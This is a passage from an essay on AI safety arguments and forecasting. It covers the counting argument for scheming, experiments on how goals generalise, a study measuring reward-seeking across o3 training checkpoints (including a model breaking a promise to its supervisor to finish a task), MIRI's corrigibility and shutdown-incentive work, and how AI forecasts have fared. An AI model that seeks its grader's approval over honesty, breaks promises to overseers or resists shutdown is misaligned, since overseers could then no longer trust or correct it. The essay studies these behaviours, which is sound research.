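different ways, all of which fit the training data perfectly. Only one is right. If we gave every possibility the same probability, we would expect the network to do no better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. Real networks usually do much better than that.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which also gave inconsistent answers about the colour of a book's cover. Training isn't equally likely to produce every possible goal. Hubinger replied that the right things to count are the settings of a network's parameters that produce each kind of behaviour, not functions. A simple, general rule may correspond to many more settings than a list of arbitrary answers does.

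This reply rescues the form of the argument but leaves it without a number. Let N be the number of goals that lead to scheming, and w the average chance that training finds any one of them, relative to its chance of finding the intended goal. If those are the only possibilities, then

P(schemer) = Nw / (1 + Nw)

If N is a million and w is one in a million, the probability is 50%. If w is one in 100 million, it is about 1%. Belrose and Pope are right that counting gives us N but not w. Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument, that training could produce a schemer in many ways and nobody has a strong reason to rule them out. But showing that an argument gives no evidence of danger doesn't show that there is no danger, and we still need to find out what w is.

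### Which goals maze agents learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question with experiments simple enough to repeat many times. They trained small networks to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. A network that does this well might have learned to pursue crosses, red things, only red crosses, or any object at all, and its training score would be the same whichever it learned.

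Twelve of the agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects. They used all 276 possible pairs from six shapes and four colours, and ran each pair 100 times. If the agents had learned arbitrary goals from among those that fitted their training, their choices should have shown no clear pattern.

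The agents' preferences were quite orderly. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using some of that agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would pick more often in held-out pairs. The predictions were correct about 90% of the time. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. Agents also kept some of their preference for the first object after training on the second, and reversing the training order could change their final preferences.

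These results support Belrose and Pope's point about method, since many goals fitted the training equally well but some were far more likely to emerge. They also support part of the original worry, because the agents had learned preferences that nobody had chosen and their training scores gave no sign of it. The agents could not have been scheming, however, because their only input was pictures of mazes, which contained no information about their being trained.

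### Reward-seeking in the o3 training run

A large language model can detect that it is in training and reason about how its grader will score it. Pursuing high scores is useful in almost every training task. If any unintended aim has a large w, pursuing high scores is a good candidate.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward and a model that aims to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained the model on them until it treated their contents as fact.

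Their first attempt failed. They taught models that one party preferred a certain programming style, and the models adopted it no matter which party it was. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, read that European Union law required a style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. So the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted style f and the users wanted the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

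gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the users want f)

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows the users. The researchers checked the method on the three copies of gpt-oss-120b, already knowing whom each one followed. In one comparison between the grader and users, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points.

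They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though this trend was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others. Its preferences between the other three parties changed much less.

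Style is harmless, so another test covered honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the opposite.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
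|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading any of the documents. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest than before, perhaps because they all discussed promises and honesty. The absolute rates are therefore less informative than the differences between the two sets.

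*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes a further check on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for high scores. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points after this training. The gap for Kimi K2.5 rose far less, which fitted Redwood's impression that the model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

This is the closest thing to a confirmed prediction in this area. Although the beliefs were planted, the training run was real, and nobody had intended to make o3 care about its grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that doesn't depend on planted beliefs. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

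The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a training-course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One student project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, and Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to show the effect. But most outside researchers can't examine checkpoints of o3, so independent confirmation would have to come from open models.

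The o3 result also only resembles the scheming that the counting argument predicts. A schemer would please the grader to protect some other goal, and the method can't distinguish a schemer from a model that wants approval for its own sake, or that has a strong habit of finding out how its work will be marked. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its reward signal if it could, and thinks it wants to solve the task only in certain kinds of programming work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

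### Why a trait spreads in training

Researchers can ask how often a trait appears in a model's attempts and how much it raises the score, instead of counting goals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for this. The researchers, who include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training set-ups. They hope it will provide a common way to test the verbal arguments that have dominated the subject.

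*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach using an equation that George Price devised in 1970 to describe evolution. In its simplest form, when each attempt is copied in proportion to its reward,

change in the average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together. For a trait that an attempt either has or lacks, this becomes

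change = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / average reward

Here p is the share of attempts with the trait, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the rest. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.5. After one round the share rises to about 15%. If the rewards stay the same, it reaches 54% after five rounds and 92% after ten. The trait spreads because it tends to occur in successful attempts, even if nobody rewards it directly, much as a neutral gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one.

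Varied training favors thinking about the grader over narrower traits. A second trait, a narrow trick, might also start at 10% and help just as much, but only in one type of task. Ten rounds of that task would bring both traits to 92%. Ten rounds, each with a different task, would still bring thinking about the grader to 92%, but the trick would reach only 15% because it helps in just one round. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

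The equation poses a problem for the counting argument because it doesn't include the number of goals a schemer might have. If a schemer and an honest model behave equally well in training, they earn equal rewards, so r₁ − r₀ is zero and selection favours neither. Which one we get would then depend on how common each pattern of thought was beforehand and on side effects of training, both of which researchers can at least try to measure.

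### MIRI's programme

The same style of reasoning also led to a research method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares later led, concluded that trial and error would be a poor way to make very powerful AI safe, because people might not be able to recover from the first serious error. Its researchers wanted to understand what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose reliably before anyone built a very powerful one.

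Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) often compared designing a safe AI with programming a computer to play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, decades before a real machine beat a world champion. In its 2014 research agenda, MIRI argued that nobody could give a comparable description of a machine that safely pursues a goal in the real world, even with unlimited computing power. The search for such a description became known as agent foundations.

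One AI safety problem, getting an AI to accept being shut down, follows from instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI expects 100 units of value if it keeps working and 0 if someone presses its off switch. It then has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. If we make shutdown worth 150, it has a reason to press the switch itself. We could set both at 100, so that it doesn't care which happens, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into other machines it designs. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

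Work on uncertainty about mathematics went better. Someone can know every rule of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a huge number is prime. Standard probability theory can't represent that doubt, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, so that no efficient strategy for betting at those probabilities can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is much too slow to be practical.

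Yudkowsky and Soares also developed functional decision theory as a rival to CDT and EDT. An agent that follows it chooses as if its decision determined the result of the same reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs. It sends $1 million to its copy, as EDT recommends, because the copy reasons the same way. In the case where a medical condition causes both smoking and cancer, it smokes, because the condition doesn't depend on its reasoning.

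In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research that involved more programming, and it kept most of the results private. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on this work, which had excited its leaders most, and said they would spend much of their time looking for more promising paths. Its agent foundations research continued. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its leaders thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to the development of more powerful systems. The agent foundations team left later that year to continue independently.

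MIRI didn't withdraw the founding arguments in either statement, and by 2024 it was more worried about extinction than before. But its bet that theory could get far enough in the time available had failed. Developers built AI by training huge networks on text, and an engineer can't look inside one and find a stated goal or a decision rule to which MIRI's theorems would apply. The best response to the danger depended much more on what kind of AI people would build than the danger itself did, so a funder in 2014 could have been right to accept the argument for danger and still have paid for research that engineers couldn't use.

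### What experiments can and cannot replace

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described two ways of thinking about future risks in his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*. In the "engineering" approach, researchers start from problems in current systems, or from minor ones they expect to grow. In the "philosophy" approach, they think about the limit of very advanced systems and take thought experiments seriously, even ones that no present system resembles.

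Steinhardt came from the engineering side but thought that most of his colleagues underrated philosophy. His evidence was that larger models had repeatedly acquired abilities that smaller ones showed no trace of, so researchers who assumed that the next system would resemble the last had often been wrong. But he also argued that findings from current systems carry over to later ones more often than philosophers expect.

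The o3 study is a good example of philosophical argument and experiment working together. Carlsmith and others had described models that pursue reward years before anyone could measure this behavior, and without that idea Højmark and colleagues would have had little reason to plant false beliefs about graders. But they couldn't have worked out from the philosophical argument how strong the effect would be, or that it would grow over a training run on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

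*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines whether we can test the most important claim in these arguments, that virtually any goal we could specify would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. The paper takes no position on whether the claim is true. We could not safely test it directly unless we already knew it was false. Less direct experiments often require building more powerful AI, which adds to any risk.

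A mathematical model would avoid that danger, but it would have to contain whatever makes the argument work. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. The model can be inaccurate in many ways, but one in which the Moon stands still is useless. For the extinction argument they derive these conditions:

- Things people care about, such as happiness, can't be simple labels in the model, because the argument depends on how hard they are to define.
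- The machine must be able to change or take apart almost anything.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The machine must have some way around restrictions, for example through other agents, copies of itself or actions its designers didn't foresee.
- The model must be an honest attempt to represent the real situation.

To prove anything with the model, experts must also be able to work out the machine's best strategy. This is difficult because every other condition makes the model more complicated. A game of poker can be simple enough to solve, but human extinction isn't one of its possible outcomes. The real world meets every condition except being solvable. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

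They add that the hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable, and that researchers may be able to split the question into parts and study each separately. The second point seems more useful to me because it describes what has been happening. These parts include whether training makes a model attend to its grader, and whether a blackmailing model has reasoned about its survival or copied its teacher. On such questions, an experiment with a few thousand runs is better evidence than any counting argument.

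We can't safely test what an AI system would do if it could defeat us. Good behavior from a model that has no chance of succeeding is limited evidence about a model that could succeed, so researchers have to argue from one case to the other. Experiments can shorten that argument by showing what kinds of motives training produces and how they change as models improve.

Applying findings about today's systems to future ones also requires assuming that the two will be similar. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, rejects that assumption. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. If a future AI uses something like that algorithm, researchers may learn little about its motives from measurements on o3, and they will again have to develop theory before they can run tests. A funder who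 expects language models to keep improving until they match the best human researchers has much less reason to pay for such theory and much more to pay for checks on the next training run.

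## How forecasts from argument compare with forecasts from base rates

A funder who wants to know whether language models will soon match the best human researchers has to rely on forecasts. Some forecasters start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, or from the average opinion of experts. Others model how AI develops and use the model to estimate a date or a probability. This second method is closer to the philosophical arguments, since its answer depends on a chain of assumptions. But the dates for some of its forecasts have passed, so we can score them.

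### Two ways to put a date on AI

A simple base-rate method is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose something hasn't happened in n years, and we start with no idea how likely it is in any one year. The chance that it happens within the next m years is then

m / (n + m + 1)

From the founding of the field in 1956 until 2022, AI researchers did not build a machine that could do everything people can. Given those 66 years without success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 17% chance of such a machine by 2036 and a 54% chance by 2100. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, so the same rule gives a 0.026% chance that we die out by 2100. But nobody had nuclear weapons or computers for nearly all of that time, so those years are weak evidence about the danger from either, and a forecaster has to decide which past cases to count.

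Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI used a model. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the techniques of the time, using comparisons such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime or that all animal brains performed during evolution. Better techniques lower that amount every year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount a developer can afford. The forecast is the year t in which

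affordable(t) = required in 2020 / g(t)

where g(t) is how many times more efficient training has become since 2020. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls that this gave about a 15% chance by 2036 and even odds by about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* puts the report's length at 169 pages. For 2036, it came out close to Laplace's one-line rule.

### The 2022 tournament

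From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate on short-term questions, and the rest were mostly experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Superforecasters are best known for starting from base rates, but they also use arguments and experts also use base rates, so comparing the two groups is not an exact comparison of the two methods.

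The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most.

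Probability theory suggests why this is hard. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.12% can therefore see at most a 0.6% chance (0.12 / 20) of getting evidence by 2030 that would move them to the other side's estimate of 20%.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

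On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
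| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models largely explains all four. So the evidence probably favours the experts' view of AI by a ratio much nearer that for one result than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying all four. The improvement surprised the experts too, but less than it surprised the superforecasters.

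### Progress since 2025

The pattern continued after the review. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. His forecasts were bolder than most.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
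| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

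Expert forecasts about mathematics were badly wrong. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

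Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether to extend the new trend or the slower one before it, so he often chose a forecast in between. He also underestimated how quickly steady exponential progress raises a test score. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 12% four years later, but doubling every year gives 64%. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same data, and choosing between them requires a theory of what drives progress.

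Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

### Errors in detailed models

People who reason from detailed models of AI progress have erred in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that had seemed fairly compelling. If those arguments had been right, models might have completed half of all eight-hour programming tasks by August. Progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

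The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) at the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It describes month by month how AI takes over AI research in 2027, the year they thought most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. Todd rates it among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

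The group's later revisions show how much such a model depends on a few inputs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to reach this point from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him.

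Suppose we start from three-hour tasks, count a work year as 2,000 hours and leave out the rest of the group's model. Reaching three-year tasks takes 11 doublings, or about 60 months at the old rate, and reaching one-year tasks takes 9.4 doublings, or about 38 months at the new one. So the date moves nearly two years earlier, partly because of a measured trend and partly because of one person's impression. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group later called it a huge weakness that nobody knows what length of task is enough, or whether any finite length is (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

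In November 2026 the group found that it had again underestimated the pace of AI progress. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Previously Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

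The forecasters haven't worked out why their model failed. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the new dates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate.

### Whether caution slowed Open Philanthropy down

Yudkowsky argues that forecasts like Cotra's did damage because a major funder acted on them. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he accused Open Philanthropy of relying on two bad estimates, Cotra's median of 30 years and Carlsmith's 5% risk of catastrophe. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner, or rated the danger higher, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

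Yudkowsky thinks the foundation trusted bad arguments, not that it was too wary of abstract ones. Both estimates came from long chains of reasoning about machines that didn't exist. Yudkowsky had published a detailed attack on Cotra's method in 2021.

A foundation that relied on superforecasters could have done worse than one that relied on Cotra's report. The report predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025, as one of the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong points out. Two years after the report, the tournament's superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. The foundation's own staff expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so if forecasters had been telling the foundation what it wanted to hear, as Yudkowsky suspected, they should have predicted earlier dates.

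Cotra's model did have a weak input. One of its main scenarios assumed that better techniques would halve the computation needed every three years, but a study of image-recognition systems that Cotra cited had found a halving about every 16 months. Over ten years, the slower rate cuts the requirement by a factor of 10 and the faster one by about 180. Another commenter thinks the model's dates were too late mainly because it left out how much AI would speed up its own development. Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson added this effect in a later model and got earlier dates. An engineer who worked on that model says the basic version existed by December 2021, before ChatGPT.

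Commenters disagree with Yudkowsky most about whether the median date determined the grants. Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, says a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He spent time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. Another commenter agrees that "30 years" and "10%" are fair summaries of the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but says they made little difference to technical grants, because most people prefer to work on scenarios they can influence.

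Each side is partly right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a dollar spent now does ten units of good if AI comes soon and one unit if it comes late.

| Chance that AI comes soon | Expected good per dollar | Share from the "soon" case |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.35 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 | 91% |

Even at 15%, most of the value comes from the case where AI arrives soon, so a funder would choose much the same projects. But at 50%, each dollar does more than twice as much good, which is a reason to spend more. Cotra made a similar point at the time in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, agreeing that the difference between 2032 and 2050 was "a big deal" and would affect the foundation's priorities.

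So the long median probably cost AI safety some money, though nobody has shown how much. There is also some sign that the foundation was cautious about reputation. According to one commenter's reading of its report on an early grant to MIRI, it could have given anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure partly for the signal it would send. However, the foundation was already funding AI safety when most people thought the subject was science fiction, and its technical grants more than tripled in 2025 largely because useful projects had become easier to find. If it had given much more money earlier, there would have been fewer good projects to fund.

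Karnofsky adds that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, since many of them wanted more alignment research and less policy work. He is defending his own decisions, but MIRI's later move from research to policy lends him some support.

Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists at Oxford. Toby Ord replied with the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median dates for human-level AI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of the eight is 2034, much earlier than Cotra's date. MacAskill said that his own view at the time had been wrong but Ord's had held up well. He also recalled AI safety researchers who were arguing for five-year timelines in 2017. He thought they were remarkably right about how AI would develop, but that their timelines were much too short.

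We can't yet be certain that Cotra was wrong. The report defined transformative AI as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, another participant, still puts his median for that at around 2045.

### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if his forecasts had been reliable. Ben Garfinkel examined them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after reading years of old papers and mailing lists. His impression was that a "dramatic and confident belief" about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that the record was worse than Garfinkel had realised. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. A couple of years later, he thought his small team might well build transformative AI by about 2010.

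These are serious misses, but they're a poor guide to the value of Yudkowsky's later arguments. Garfinkel chose the cases to challenge people who defer to Yudkowsky, so they aren't a random sample. Yudkowsky's record also includes writing about the danger from AI long before most researchers took it seriously.

His recent forecasts are hard to score because he rarely gives dates. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though he said at the time that it wasn't very serious. In the 2025 discussion he said he had mostly told people that nobody knows, and that this is better than "a bunch of wrong stuff". That is a fair standard for a critic, but a funder has to decide how much to spend this year, which implies some view about dates.

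### How far a good record carries

Recent successes are also easier to remember than old failures. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. It also lists a prediction by I. J. Good, who originated the argument that an intelligent enough machine would design still better ones. He thought such a machine would probably exist by 2000. AI companies now take his argument seriously, but anyone who had planned around his date would have been decades early.

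A list of failures doesn't show how often forecasts fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also tracks successes, and by September 2026 only one of its five settled predictions had come true. But it selects the most prominent claims, and it counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true a year late. Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, when anyone who habitually expected fast progress would have looked like a good forecaster. To compare the two methods fairly, we would need a large set of forecasts collected before the results were known.

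Being right about when AI will advance is also weak evidence about whether it will cause extinction. Suppose a sceptic gives a 25% chance to very powerful AI by 2100 and a 1.5% chance that such AI would kill everyone, for a total of about 0.38%. If the last two years of progress convinced them that powerful AI was certain to arrive by then, their estimate would rise to 1.5%, still only half the median among the tournament's experts. The remaining gap comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do and whether people could control it, which benchmark scores don't settle.

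None of this helps a funder decide whether to trust anthropic reasoning or ECL. Kokotajlo's record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to listen to him about when AI might automate research, but it isn't evidence about which reference class we belong to or whether distant agents choose as we do. No forecasting tournament could score answers to those two questions.

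## Weighing one surprising argument against other evidence

A funder who can't test an argument still has to decide how much weight to give it relative to everything else they know. Karnofsky faced this problem at GiveWell when comparing charities with almost nothing in common, and he proposed a rule that gives uncertain arguments limited influence.

### Two ways to compare two charities

In his essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky imagines a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research that might improve the odds of people eventually settling space.

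Sequence thinking means making a decision with a single model that links estimates in a chain. Suppose a donor is comparing two charities. The donor estimates how many lives Charity A saves per dollar, then halves the figure because the evidence may be overstated and halves it again because the organisation may be badly run. For Charity B, the donor multiplies a small improvement in the odds of space settlement by the enormous value of success. The donor then cuts the result by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer Charity A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better track record.

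These cuts leave Charity A with a quarter of its original estimate and Charity B with 1/8,000 of its own. Charity B still has the higher estimate if it started more than 2,000 times as high as Charity A's, which is easy to achieve when the estimate includes everyone who might ever live in space.

Cluster thinking means weighing several models while limiting the influence of the uncertain ones. The donor again does both calculations, but counts the one for Charity B as only weak evidence for it. The calculation for Charity A is less impressive but more reliable. Expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organisation also favour Charity A, so the donor chooses it.

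Both donors use the same facts, but the second one "sandboxes" the uncertain calculation, so it can't dominate the decision however large its result. Karnofsky's example is a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty. In cluster thinking, this argument gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that animal welfare is 10 times as promising.

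The limit depends on robustness, which is how likely a conclusion is to hold up given more information and better models. Robustness is different from probability. We can be very sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% chance that a new charity will fail for some unforeseen reason is only a guess. Sequence thinking normally treats the two figures alike.

Karnofsky usually combines cluster thinking with "regression to normality", which means demanding more robust support for arguments with stranger practical conclusions. One way to do this is to treat "conventional wisdom is right" as one of the models being weighed. A robust enough calculation can still outweigh conventional wisdom, as when an engineer who has calculated that a bridge will hold doesn't need to poll other people.

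### Deciding and exploring

Karnofsky has several reasons for trusting cluster thinking with decisions. One badly estimated step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and successful forecasting systems usually combine several models without letting one dominate. If one model in such a system gave an answer 10 billion times larger than the others, the programmers would suspect a bug.

He also imagines a drunk person who has calculated that jumping from a height would have excellent consequences. The drunk could lower the estimate to allow for being drunk, but would have to decide how much to lower it with the same impaired judgement. A firm rule against unusual and dangerous acts works better. It also protects against people who justify obvious harm now by pointing to a speculative benefit later.

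Karnofsky's other main reason is that he expects most of a donation's impact to come from effects nobody has thought of, and he thinks expert opinion and ordinary morality often predict whether those effects will be good or bad. If he is right, someone partway up one of Bostrom's ladders, who can't list the remaining steps, can still get useful guidance by asking what experienced people think of the plan.

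The forecasting evidence is the most concrete of these reasons, but it comes mostly from subjects such as elections, where forecasters can check their methods against many results. It is less clear that the lesson applies to space settlement. Caution can also lead to errors when the world is changing in an unusual way, as the superforecasters found with AI.

Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it lets people follow an idea past the point where convention would stop them. It also makes each assumption explicit, so others can find any mistakes. GiveWell used it heavily to investigate charities but much less to make the final choice.

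Helen Toner commented on the essay that cluster thinking can look a lot like rationalisation, because when someone refutes one of your reasons, you produce another. Karnofsky agreed that it is often hard to tell the difference, and said he made mistakes in both directions. As a partial remedy, Nick Beckstead suggested re-examining the other nine arguments whenever one out of ten is badly weakened.

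### Shrinking an estimate towards the average

Karnofsky had earlier tried to justify this caution with probability theory. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more.

The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. If we do the same for the restaurants, the first one's score falls to 3.97, while the second one's falls only to 4.70.

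A similar method works for estimates of how much good a project does. We start with a prior, which is our view of how good such projects usually are before we see the estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate x has a normally distributed error with standard deviation e. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the result for GiveWell:

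adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which the more precise figure gets more weight. Suppose projects of some kind usually do about 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new one will do 100. If the error in that estimate is 50, the adjusted estimate is

(1 + 100/2,500) / (1 + 1/2,500) ≈ 1.04

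The impressive estimate makes almost no difference. If careful research reduces the error to 10, the adjusted estimate is still 1.98. It reaches 50.5 only if the error falls to 1, which is equal to the spread of the prior.

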